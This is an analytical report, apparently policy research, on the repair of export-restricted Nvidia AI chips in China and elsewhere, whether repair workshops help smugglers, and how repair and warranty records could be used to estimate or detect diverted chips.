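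Reuters may simply have left out the exceptions. Nvidia may instead be subject to instructions that haven't been made public. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence exception without notice, and it first restricted the A100 by writing to Nvidia directly. Or Nvidia may have decided that a small repair business in China isn't worth the legal risk. It isn't possible to tell from the published rules which explanation is correct.

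According to the same report, buying, selling and repairing Nvidia GPUs is legal in China, so a workshop in Shenzhen can openly advertise a repair that US law prohibits Nvidia from performing. The report's sources still asked for anonymity because they feared scrutiny from the US or Chinese government.

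## Independent repair and refurbishment, and whether it helps smugglers

Most public information about the Chinese workshops comes from two firms in Shenzhen that spoke to Reuters for its July 2025 report. They said about a dozen small companies were offering to repair advanced Nvidia chips. The two firms mainly repaired H100s, which the United States restricted before they went on sale, so very few of the H100s in China can have arrived lawfully.

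### What the Shenzhen firms told Reuters

The larger firm's owners had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before they took on AI chips in late 2024. Orders grew so quickly that they set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, according to a Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on the fault. The second firm rented out GPUs until 2025, when it switched to repairs. It says it can repair up to 200 chips a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original selling price, which would be roughly $3,200 for an H100 at the 2024 price.

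Both monthly figures are upper limits from the firms themselves, and Reuters published no count of completed jobs to compare them with. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't look up the companies' accounts or ask their customers, and a co-owner has a reason to say business is good. The services also include software tests and fan repairs, so some of the "repairs" may be quick jobs on chips that were never seriously broken.

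Later retellings lost the distinction between capacity and actual repairs. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* says the second firm fixes around 200 chips a month, but Reuters wrote only that it could repair up to that many. At full capacity, the two firms together could repair 8,400 chips a year. The total would reach tens of thousands only if most of the other ten or so firms were about as large as the second, and nobody has reported their size.

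The larger firm's social media advertising shows a test room with space for 256 servers, where it runs repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. At eight chips per server, 500 chips would fill 63 servers. The firm could test every chip for a month and use only a quarter of the room, so its size is a poor guide to how many chips pass through it.

The demand for repairs is easy to believe. An owner whose H100 failed in July 2025 could have bought H20s, which Nvidia had just received permission to sell in China again. But a server with eight H20s was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan ($139,400), or about $17,000 per chip, and the H20 is much less suited than the H100 to training large models. Repairing the H100 cost less than a sixth of the H20's per-chip price.

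### What Gamers Nexus saw in Zhengzhou

Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, filmed the repair process at a workshop in Zhengzhou for its August 2025 documentary *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*. The workshop tests about 50 cards a day. Customers all over China send in their cards, many after seeing the owner's repair videos on Bilibili, a Chinese video site.

The crew watched technicians rebuild an RTX 4090, a restricted gaming card. The card worked, but it had already been repaired six times, and the workshop had recorded the repairs in order on the card. The technicians expected the old board to fail again, so they moved its valuable parts to a new, custom-made one. They heated the old board to about 260°C for around five minutes and lifted off the processor. They removed the memory chips with hot air, cleaned everything, applied fresh balls of solder and mounted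 the parts on the new board. It had room for twice as many memory chips, so the card went from 24 to 48 gigabytes. The job took about two hours, and the card started on the first try.

The workshop said it succeeds 99% of the time when moving a working processor to a new board. The share of broken cards it can rescue must be lower, because some have dead processors.

The crew saw only gaming cards on the bench. An H100's processor and memory share a package, so heating the package also heats the memory stacks, and a technician can't double the memory by soldering more chips to the board. The film is good evidence that Chinese workshops can move a processor between boards cheaply and routinely, but weaker evidence that they can do so with an H100. The Shenzhen firms do have an obvious incentive to learn.

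Steve Burke, who made the film, said in ChinaTalk's interview *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that the part that fails is usually a transistor or capacitor costing about three cents, while the processor survives. Workshops with no illicit intent keep restricted processors in circulation by fixing such faults. Burke's account is probably right for gaming cards, but it is too optimistic for AI modules, because memory faults were the largest category in ByteDance's fleet and a module with worn-out memory may need a whole new package.

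Burke also said that American workshops rarely, if ever, modify memory like this. High labour costs are one reason. The job takes skilled technicians two hours, which is worthwhile in Zhengzhou, where the finished 48-gigabyte card sells for about 20,000 yuan ($2,800).

### Where the parts come from

Small components are easy to buy. In Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, Gamers Nexus met a trader who sells transistors, capacitors and other parts to factories and repair shops. The Zhengzhou workshop gets its custom boards from an outside supplier and buys memory chips online. It also strips usable components from every board it can't repair.

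None of these sources can supply the processor package of an H100, which has to come from another H100. A workshop that combines two broken modules gets at most one working module for each good processor. Repair therefore slows the loss of chips already in China and can add to the stock only if broken modules arrive from elsewhere.

Factories are one possible source of parts. Burke told ChinaTalk that Chinese factories assemble many of the boards, including many for the Hopper generation, and that it is unclear what happens to the ones that fail inspection. Burke had seen an accelerator at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that appeared to contain parts from defective units or spares. Vinci Chow, the economics lecturer who built the university's servers, told Gamers Nexus that the university had obtained its A100s legally, shortly before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The US had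 restricted exports of the chips that August, but buying them is legal in Hong Kong even if the export broke US law, so it is unclear whether smuggling was involved. One of the A100s began as a module and was converted for use in an ordinary server.

A maker of gaming cards told Gamers Nexus that there was little oversight of rejected boards, but Gamers Nexus also reports that manufacturers of server-grade products are under fairly tight control. Processors could also come from failed modules that customers abroad keep instead of returning, though no public case connects such a module to a Chinese workshop.

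### Prices in 2026

Black-market prices rose sharply in 2026, mainly because of a crackdown on smuggling that included the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder in March. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025. By April it cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million), against $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, which summarises a Financial Times report from June, puts Nvidia's own version of the server at more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, or five to six times the US price. That figure is the top of a range of asking prices,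 so actual sale prices may have been well below it.

Prices for older hardware also rose. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price by June and were selling for up to $82,000. If each server holds the usual eight chips, that is about $10,000 per chip, up from about $3,400.

The price increase makes repairing an A100 much more worthwhile. Suppose a repair costs $2,100, the middle of the larger Shenzhen firm's range, fails 30% of the time, and must be paid for even if it fails. At the late-2025 price of $3,400 per chip, trying a repair before buying another used A100 saves the owner about $290 on average. At the following summer's price of $10,250, it saves about $5,100, which would have made A100 repair a good business for a workshop that could barely justify it before.

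These A100 prices are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gave a black-market price of $20,000 to $30,000 for a single A100 in July 2025. That summer, a dealer sent Gamers Nexus a price list with the 80-gigabyte version at 75,000 yuan, or around $10,400. The cheap servers of late 2025 may have held the older 40-gigabyte version, fewer than eight chips, or chips in poor condition. The threefold rise is probably more reliable than the price per chip.

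### Repair of newer chips

There is little public evidence of H200 and Blackwell repair in China. The Zhengzhou workshop had seen only a few RTX 5090s, Blackwell gaming cards that are also restricted, because few were in use yet. Traders told Reuters in 2025 that customers were turning to the B200, at more than 3 million yuan for an eight-chip server. Those servers are now reaching the age at which some will need repair.

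Rack-scale systems would be harder for a small workshop to repair. One such system, the GB300 rack that loan documents place in Shanghai, was at a site called the Yangtze River Delta Project, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). To test a repaired part from such a rack properly, a workshop would need matching liquid cooling and networking, and ideally a second rack. At 2026 prices, somebody may well decide the investment is worthwhile.

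### Refurbishers outside China

Outside China, Nvidia's own service network and the server makers handle authorised repairs. Their provenance checks are the warranty checks described earlier, which cover who bought the product, not where the chip was running.

Independent repairers have no warranty to enforce, so they have less reason to check anything. One of them, Ensei, advertises openly. It is registered in Hong Kong and does its repairs in Japan. According to Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, it fixes H100s and H200s for $2,000 to $8,000, usually within two weeks, and gives a 90-day warranty. It accepts shipments from anywhere, handles the customs documents and gets parts through suppliers in China. If it can't fix a module, the customer pays only $350 for the diagnosis.

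Ensei asks a new customer for the GPU model, the number of units and the symptoms. Its page doesn't mention proof of purchase, serial-number checks or questions about export history. It may ask for these later, and customs forms would at least require a sender and a description. But a check would be easy to advertise and might reassure honest customers.

Some of its technical claims deserve caution. It offers to replace individual memory stacks inside the package, which normally takes a chip-packaging plant's equipment, and it publishes no results. It turns away B200s because they are still under Nvidia's warranty. Most H200s should still be under warranty too, since they went on sale in 2024 and the warranty normally lasts three years. Someone who pays for an outside repair of a recent H200 might have only a short parts warranty from a server maker, might have bought the server second-hand,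 or might have a chip that Nvidia would refuse to service.

Ensei will also send an engineer to a customer's data centre anywhere in the world, which it promotes as a way to avoid "chain-of-custody headaches". This helps honest operators because the module never leaves the building, but it also means the repair creates no customs record of the module. US law would still prohibit the engineer from repairing a chip they knew was smuggled, but the authorities would have little chance of finding out.

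Some manufacturers let anyone look up a serial number's warranty status, so an independent repairer could check it at almost no cost. Bloomberg's reporters used such a lookup to trace the GB300 rack to Gigabyte. The lookup wouldn't show who the lawful buyer was, but the repairer could compare the listed model and warranty period with the customer's story.

### What a repair is worth

The financial value of repair to the owner of a smuggled chip can be estimated from four numbers. Let *f* be the share of chips that fail each year, *P* the price of a replacement in China, *R* the repair fee and *u* the share of failed chips that nobody can repair. The expected loss per chip each year is:

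without repair: f × P

with repair: f × (R + u × P)

Take a failure rate of 9%, the top of the range estimated earlier, a price of $45,000 for an H100, the low end of Thubron's range, and a fee of $2,100. No workshop publishes the share it can't repair, so the 30% used here is an assumption. Then:

without repair: 0.09 × $45,000 = $4,050

with repair: 0.09 × ($2,100 + 0.3 × $45,000) ≈ $1,400

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The A100 prices are the ones derived from James's figures.

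| Chip and price | Failure rate | Not repairable | Yearly loss without repair | Yearly loss with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $45,000 | 9% | 30% | $4,050 | $1,400 |
| H100 at $45,000 | 9% | 60% | $4,050 | $2,620 |
| H100 at $45,000 | 3% | 30% | $1,350 | $470 |
| A100 at $10,250 | 9% | 30% | $920 | $470 |
| A100 at $3,400 | 9% | 30% | $310 | $280 |

In the first case, about $1,200 of the remaining $1,400 annual loss comes from chips that nobody can fix, so the workshop's success rate matters far more than its fee. Repairing every chip would reduce the loss to about $190 a year, while free repairs at the same success rate would reduce it only to about $1,200.

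The model leaves out the cost of an idle machine, which can exceed the repair fee. The Standard reports rents for B300 servers of up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $27,000. At that rent, an owner whose server is idle for two weeks would lose around $13,000, several times what the larger Shenzhen firm charges for a repair. A workshop that returns a module in three days is therefore worth much more to the owner than one that takes a month.

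For export controls, the number of working chips matters more than the owner's costs. Suppose smugglers have brought 10,000 chips into China and nobody replaces the ones that are lost. If 9% fail each year and none are repaired, about 7,500 would still work after three years. If workshops could fix 70% of the failures, about 9,200 would. The difference of nearly 1,700 chips is equivalent to smuggling in another 210 servers. At an annual failure rate of 3%, the difference would be only about 600 chips.

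### Whether smuggling is a "nonstarter" without Nvidia's support

Nvidia argues that chips without official support aren't worth having. When Reuters asked about the workshops, the company called the use of restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". That month it also called building data centres from smuggled products a "losing proposition", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. A year later, after Taiwanese authorities detained one of its employees, it repeated that diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

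The economic half of this claim is hard to defend. By June 2026, buyers were paying $550,000 to $700,000 more for a B300 server than it cost in the United States, depending on which US price is used. Even at a 9% annual failure rate with no repairs, a $1.1 million server would lose only about $99,000 of hardware a year. Buyers who accept the markup are unlikely to be put off by that loss. They can also buy spares, as Cao and colleagues did for their second-hand cluster. A B300 server that cost 7 million yuan and earned the top rent would pay for itself in about three years, before electricity and other running costs.

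Institutional buyers don't seem to insist on official support either. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American research group that studies illicit networks, lists a contract for four A100s awarded by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. The chips might be old stock that entered China lawfully, but the institute was still willing to buy from outside Nvidia's network. The lender that accepted the GB300 rack as security presumably also expected it to keep its value.

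Nvidia told Reuters in April 2026 that diversion becomes riskier as systems grow larger and more complex, which is plausible. A single H100 card is fairly easy to repair because a workshop can test it in an ordinary server. A liquid-cooled rack depends on 72 GPUs, their links and their built-in software working together, so its owner may struggle to find a fault without Nvidia's internal tools. Withholding updates may be less effective than withholding spare parts, because Nvidia publishes its ordinary data-centre drivers on its website.

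Nvidia would like smuggling to look unimportant and the workshops would like their service to look indispensable, so buyers' behaviour is better evidence than either side's claims. Buyers have kept paying more for smuggled chips. Nvidia's refusal to service these chips makes them more expensive to own, especially the newest ones, but prices have risen too far for the trade to be called a "nonstarter".

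### Whether repair causes smuggling

The timing is consistent with repair simply following smuggling. The larger Shenzhen firm began repairing AI chips in late 2024, more than two years after the United States restricted the H100, and the second followed in 2025. Reuters' sources attributed growing demand for repairs to chips that had been running around the clock for years. The first buyers of smuggled chips took the risk when far fewer workshops could repair them.

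But a buyer in 2026 knows that the workshops exist, and may pay more for a chip because of it. In the H100 example, repair saves about $2,650 a year, or nearly $8,000 over three years, and a buyer who expected that saving could offer the smuggler up to that much more. That isn't trivial, given that an H100 in China cost $13,000 to $21,000 more than the 2024 price elsewhere. With a 3% failure rate, the three-year saving falls to about $2,600, which would probably make little difference to the decision to buy.

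Workshops do create demand for smuggling in the case of gaming cards. Gamers Nexus was in contact with a man who drives around the United States buying RTX 4090s for $2,000 each and sending them to China. He preferred them to the newer 5090 because Chinese workshops could turn them into 48-gigabyte cards for AI. Gamers Nexus also understood that some people in this trade ship only the bare card, since replacement coolers are cheap and plentiful in China. Leaving out the cooler makes the card cheaper to send.

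He made just under $300 per card, before petrol and hotels, so even a small fall in what Chinese buyers would pay might have put him out of business. The same isn't true of someone selling B300 servers at twice the US price. A workshop also can't upgrade an AI module in the same way, because its memory is inside the package. For AI chips, repair probably helps mainly by keeping existing units in use. It may also support prices a little, but it is unlikely to be the reason anyone smuggles a server.

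### Ways that repair could help smugglers

The table grades eight possible routes by the public evidence for each. "Documented" means a participant or eyewitness has described it happening with restricted chips. "Hypothetical" means the steps look feasible, but no public account describes anyone taking them for this purpose.

| Route | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping smuggled AI chips in service | Documented | Two Shenzhen firms said they mainly repair H100s |
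| Making smuggled cards more valuable | Documented for gaming cards | Gamers Nexus filmed the upgrade, and a smuggler named it as the reason for buying 4090s |
| Using a testing firm as a stop on the way to China | Documented, by one eyewitness | Burke's account of a company in Taiwan |
| Getting replacements through false warranty claims | Shown only for other goods | The Cisco frauds |
| Building working AI chips from factory rejects | Hypothetical | One accelerator that appeared to contain such parts, possibly acquired lawfully |
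| Giving a smuggled processor a lawful serial number | Hypothetical | Workshops move processors between gaming cards, but for ordinary reasons |
| Sending smuggled modules abroad for repair | Hypothetical | Ensei accepts shipments from anywhere |
| Importing broken modules as scrap and reviving them | Hypothetical | Repairers use broken boards for parts |

Server testing firms can also give smugglers cover, although the machines they handle are new rather than broken. Burke told ChinaTalk that he visited a Taiwanese company that tests servers for other firms and had Grace Blackwell systems on the premises. Someone there said that a Chinese company had hired the firm and that the machines would go to China after testing. Burke wasn't allowed to film this, and his film doesn't name the company, so the account rests on his word alone. A company in Singapore told Gamers Nexus that it knew of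 similar arrangements. A shipment to such a firm has a credible technical purpose, and an exporter who checked would find real test benches.

Of the hypothetical routes, giving a smuggled processor a new serial number would be the hardest to detect. The Zhengzhou workshop moves processors to other boards because the old ones wear out, and a workshop in Shenzhen could do the same to an H100 without intending to disguise it.

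Sending modules abroad for repair makes less sense for an owner in China, who would have to take a smuggled chip back across a border, with customs papers, for a repair available in Shenzhen at a similar price. Sending them abroad would suit someone holding diverted chips in a country without such repair workshops, for instance a front company in Southeast Asia that can't risk a warranty claim.

Importing scrap could matter more if prices stay high. A broken H100 still needs a licence to go to China, but a customs officer may look less closely at a crate of failed circuit boards than at a new server. At $45,000 for a working chip, a smuggler could pay several thousand dollars for each broken one, plus the repair fee, and still profit if only one in three could be repaired. Smugglers would buy from owners who are allowed to keep their failed modules and from recyclers who don't ask what happens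 to them.

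## What repair and warranty data can reveal about smuggled chips

Repairs leave records, such as entries in a workshop's order book or serial numbers on warranty claims. Smugglers falsify sales records to hide where their chips are going, so investigators might learn more from repair and warranty records. A workshop's turnover could indicate how many chips are in use in China, and a warranty claim could identify a particular diverted chip. A customer that has thousands of chips but makes no claims might also be suspicious.

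### Estimating the number of chips from repairs

The installed base is the number of chips of a given kind in use in a place. Suppose workshops repair *R* chips a year, a share *f* of all chips fails each year, and owners send a share *s* of the failed ones to those workshops. The installed base is then:

N = R / (f × s)

The two Shenzhen firms that spoke to Reuters have a combined capacity of 8,400 repairs a year. If they were working at full capacity, the formula gives these results:

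| Yearly failure rate | All failed chips go to the two firms | Half do | A quarter do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 280,000 | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 9% | 93,000 | 187,000 | 373,000 |
| 15% | 56,000 | 112,000 | 224,000 |
| 35% | 24,000 | 48,000 | 96,000 |

The 3% and 9% rates are within the range estimated earlier for a large, heavily used fleet. A rate of 15% might be realistic for chips that have been used heavily for years, and 35% is the middle of the range implied by what industry sources told Reuters in the report carried by BNN Bloomberg. A higher failure rate implies a smaller installed base, because fewer chips are needed to produce the same number of repairs. If a workshop owner exaggerates both the failure rate and the number of repairs, the two errors partly cancel out in the estimate of the installed base.

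The share of failed chips that reaches the two firms is even harder to estimate than the failure rate. About ten other firms offer the same service, some owners have their own technicians, and some broken chips end up as spare parts. If half of all failed chips went to a workshop and the two firms received a quarter of those, their share would be one in eight, and the figures in the last column would double.

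The repair count is uncertain too. If the firms worked at half capacity, every figure in the table would halve. A count of completed repairs also misses chips that workshops strip for parts, as GamersNexus saw them do with dead boards. A workshop that builds one working module from two broken ones may record a single repair.

### Lawful chips in the same workshops

Even an exact count of the chips in use in China would overstate the number smuggled, because it would include A100s, A800s and H800s that arrived before the United States restricted them. These chips are now old and mostly out of warranty, so they probably make up a larger share of repairs than of the chips in use.

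It would also include H20s. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, China imported almost $18 billion worth of them between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the temporary ban of April 2025. Together they had the processing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's processing power, so this would be around 1.5 million chips. Most were too new to need an independent workshop in mid-2025, but if one in 1,000 went to the two firms each year, they would take up nearly a fifth of the firms' capacity.

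A breakdown of repairs by model would solve much of this problem. Both firms said they mostly repair H100s, nearly all of which must have reached China unlawfully. If H100s made up 60% of the 8,400 repairs, 9% of H100s failed each year and half of the failed chips went to the two firms, there would be about 112,000 H100s in China, almost all of them smuggled.

For other models, whether a repair suggests smuggling depends on its date. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). An H200 being repaired in Shenzhen before then was almost certainly smuggled, but one that arrives for repair in December 2026 may have entered China under a licence. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that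 the January rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Actual deliveries have been far smaller, but if they resumed on that scale, a count of H200 repairs would be weak evidence of smuggling.

### Comparison with other estimates

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Its better-known figure of 660,000 is in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion. The number of chips is the right figure to compare with repairs, because a B200 is a single module to repair even though it counts as more than two H100s.

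Epoch AI's estimate combines the results of two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports of chips leaving the lawful supply chain. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, more than four-fifths of them in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. It assumes, as its central case, that a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

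The other method multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. It draws on earlier work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure and estimated 378,000 chips for the two years. Because the three estimates share data and methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

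Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in the Supermicro case got about 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion. At the same price per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips, though some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. Procurement records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months, and considers this almost certainly an undercount.

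The repair figures are compatible with Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips. The two firms' repair capacity is 1.8% of that total, which would match a failure rate of 3.6% if half the failed chips went to them. But other reasonable assumptions fit a total of 100,000 chips just as well. The repair data give a less precise estimate than Epoch AI's, because the highest figure in the repair table is almost 50 times the lowest, while the top of Epoch AI's interval is only about five times the bottom. The repair figures also date from July 2025, before many of the chips in Epoch AI's total had arrived.

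Better repair data could still be useful, because none of the other methods depends on it. A workshop's regular customers presumably know how many H100s they own and how many they sent for repair last year. Figures from a few of them would show what share of chips in use reaches a workshop each year, with no need for a separate estimate of the failure rate. However, customers who shared these figures would be admitting that they own restricted chips, and Reuters' sources were already reluctant to attract official attention.

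### Stolen graphics cards in Vietnam

The warranty system has exposed illicit GPUs at least once, although they were stolen gaming cards rather than smuggled AI chips. On 29 October 2021, thieves took a shipment of RTX 30-series cards from a truck travelling from San Francisco to Southern California. The cards belonged to EVGA, an American company that built graphics cards around Nvidia's processors. Four days later, a company representative posting as EVGA_JacobF (2021) announced that EVGA would not register the stolen cards or honour their warranties. Buyers could check whether a card was stolen by entering its serial number on EVGA's website.

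The following January, Duy Nguyen bought an RTX 3080 Ti from Nguyen Cong Computer, a well-known retailer in Vietnam. Digital Trends reports that when Nguyen tried to register the card, a message identified its serial number as belonging to the stolen shipment. The retailer had been selling the cards with a one-month warranty instead of EVGA's usual one to three years. Notebookcheck's *A stolen truckload of EVGA GeForce RTX 30 GPUs turns up* reports that the retailer apologised and offered full refunds, and that the wholesaler recalled the shipment it had supplied.

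One customer's registration therefore led to a batch of stolen cards on the other side of the Pacific. In *Stolen EVGA RTX 30-series GPUs go around the world*, however, Carnevale doubted that EVGA would recover many of them, because an owner who returned one would be giving up a scarce product bought at a decent price.

EVGA had a big advantage over a company looking for diverted AI chips. It knew which cards were missing and could flag their serial numbers within days, and nobody could have bought one legitimately from EVGA. A diverted AI chip has usually been sold to a real company with a real invoice, and that company does not intend to report it missing. Until an investigation identifies the chip, a serial-number check will show only that it is under warranty.

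### When a claim doesn't match the sales record

Without a list of missing chips, a manufacturer would have to look for claims from the wrong country or the wrong owner. A serial number doesn't contain a location, so the evidence has to come from the rest of the claim. The customer fills in the address on the form and could enter a false one. A courier's record of where it collected the failed module is more reliable, and an engineer who replaced the module on site would know for certain where it was.

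How suspicious a location is often depends on the chip model. The only innocent explanation for a claim from Shanghai for a B300 is an error in the record, but a claim for an A100 may come from a customer who bought it in 2021, before it was restricted. Many of the Hong Kong RTX 4090 owners described by Zuhair had also bought their cards before the restriction.

A claim from the wrong owner is usually weaker evidence. The buyer of a used server may not know that the warranty stayed with the first owner. Nvidia excludes second-hand buyers even from the warranty on the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. The name on a claim may also belong to a reseller, because Nvidia tells most customers to contact their distributor or reseller first. A Singapore reseller's claim for a module in Jakarta would look like a mismatch even if nothing was wrong.

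False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer receives 10,000 claims a year, 50 of them for diverted chips, and its records show a mismatch for 80% of the diverted chips and 2% of the rest. It would flag 40 diverted chips and 199 legitimate ones, so about one flagged claim in six would involve a diverted chip. A mismatch should therefore lead to questions rather than an accusation. Requesting an invoice and an explanation for 239 claims a year would be manageable for a company of Nvidia's size.

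Two simultaneous warranty claims for the same serial number could be a sign of smuggling. OODA Loop relays a report that some smugglers copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers they had bought and put them on other servers. If the real server then broke down in China and the one with the copied number broke down in Malaysia, the manufacturer could receive a claim for each. A typing error could also cause this, but the manufacturer could rule that out by asking both customers for a photograph of the server and the serial numbers of the modules inside.

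A manufacturer that notices such a mismatch may have legal reasons to pursue it. In a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren cites BIS guidance on red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination or user. A company that can't explain a red flag and goes ahead anyway risks being treated as if it had known of the violation. The guidance also warns companies against avoiding such information, according to an earlier letter published by the committee.

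### Who would contact the manufacturer

People who know their chip was smuggled are unlikely to ask Nvidia for help. Nvidia has said publicly that it does not service diverted products, and a claim would draw attention to the chip. Paying a Shenzhen workshop a few thousand dollars is safer. Warranty claims on smuggled chips therefore come disproportionately from people who don't know the chip was smuggled or don't realise that a support request could reveal it.

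The Vietnamese buyer was one such person, but similar buyers of AI chips may be rare, because anyone in China who buys an H100 from a trader can easily find out that the United States restricts it. A technician at the buyer's data centre may know less about the purchase, especially if the chips were a small part of a bigger order. C4ADS found that the universities' chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts with suppliers that lacked credentials. Someone in a university computing department might open a support case without hesitating, particularly since Nvidia doesn't require an active entitlement to open one.

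The number of suspicious claims is a poor guide to the number of smuggled chips. If 100,000 smuggled chips fail at 5% a year and one failure in 1,000 leads to a claim, the manufacturer will see five claims a year. It would also see five from 5,000 smuggled chips at the same failure rate if one failure in 50 led to a claim. Publicity about a successful detection might reduce claims the next year without reducing smuggling.

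A clean record of warranty claims would be weak evidence that chips aren't being diverted, because the people with the most to hide may never file a claim. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a position he has since abandoned. In the June 2026 letter, Warren asked what records Nvidia's audit committee had received in support of such statements, and whether the committee had evaluated the company's monitoring of products after sale. Warranty claims would be an obvious part of that monitoring.

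No support request is publicly known to have revealed a diverted AI chip. Investigators and reporters have found restricted chips in China by other means, such as the loan documents that led to Gigabyte. Bloomberg found others through a company's report of a sale. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company Sharetronic had sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025. The model numbers showed that the servers must have contained chips restricted at the time, but not exactly which chips or where they came from.

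The 308 servers would hold 2,464 chips at eight each, and about 25 to 220 of those chips should need replacing each year. No public account mentions anyone reporting these failures to a manufacturer. The owner may have used a repair workshop, or a manufacturer may have refused a suspicious claim without telling anyone. Manufacturers don't publish rejected claims, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that they never detect smuggled chips.

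Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, show that ordinary support doesn't necessarily expose restricted chips. In a January letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate commercial customer and given it standard technical support. The committee also says DeepSeek runs on restricted chips. The support may have been for hardware DeepSeek had bought lawfully, such as H800s, in which case Nvidia's engineers would have had no reason to ask what else it owned.

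### Customers that never report a failure

Chips fail everywhere, so a large fleet that never produces a warranty claim may not be where its owner says it is. This idea follows from the failure rates given earlier and doesn't come from a known investigation. If a fleet has *n* chips, a share *f* fails each year and the customer claims for a share *c* of those failures, the expected number of claims over *t* years is:

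λ = n × f × c × t

If 1% of 4,096 chips fail in a year and only one failure in ten leads to a claim, about four claims are expected that year. If claims arrive independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of claims. Here that is about 1.7%.

The table applies the same cautious assumptions to two fleets from the smuggling cases, at eight chips per server.

| Fleet | Chips | Period | Expected claims | Chance of none |
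|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Tiger's order in Taiwan | 1,040 | 1 year | 1.0 | 35% |
| The example above | 4,096 | 1 year | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Servers counted in the Supermicro audit | 16,856 | 1 month | 1.4 | 25% |
| Servers counted in the Supermicro audit | 16,856 | 3 months | 4.2 | 1.5% |

For Flying Tiger, a year without warranty claims would be almost no evidence of smuggling. The much larger fleet in the Supermicro case should have produced a claim within a few months if it was running. Dummy servers can't have GPU failures, whatever serial numbers they carry, so they would produce no claims. But Tom's Hardware describes the dummies as sitting in a warehouse, where real servers wouldn't produce claims either.

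The weakest assumption is that each customer claims for one failure in ten, which could be true on average but wrong for nearly every customer. If one customer in ten claims for every failure and the other nine get all their repairs elsewhere, the average is still one in ten, but a randomly chosen customer has at least a 90% chance of making no claims, however large its fleet. The calculation is therefore useful only if the manufacturer already has reason to think that this particular customer would contact it.

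Failures also tend to bunch together. Ten of the failures in Lablup's cluster came from only seven servers. If claims do the same, the four expected claims represent about three independent events, and the chance of no claims rises from 1.7% to about 6%. A manufacturer with hundreds of customers of this size would see a few of them make no claims each year by chance alone.

### Innocent reasons for having no claims

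A fleet may be waiting for its data centre to be finished. This explanation is good for a few months but becomes less convincing with time, because 4,096 H100s cost about $131 million at the 2024 price and earn nothing while in storage. The customer should also be able to say when the building will open and show an inspector the machines. The inspector would need to switch some of them on, as the Supermicro case showed.

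Spare modules can also delay claims. At a 1% annual failure rate, about 41 of 4,096 chips would fail each year, so a customer with 50 spares could get through the first year without contacting anyone. By the end of the third year, there would have been about 123 failures, and the customer would need more spares. A manufacturer that knows how many spares it sold can estimate when they should run out.

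Maintenance by another company is harder to rule out. Most claims for Nvidia's chips go through a server maker or reseller, so Nvidia could easily receive no claims in a customer's name even if that customer's chips fail every week. The server maker is better placed to notice that claims are missing, but only while its warranty lasts. Supermicro's standard parts warranty on its GPU systems ends after one year, and it isn't suspicious for an operator to switch to an independent repairer after that.

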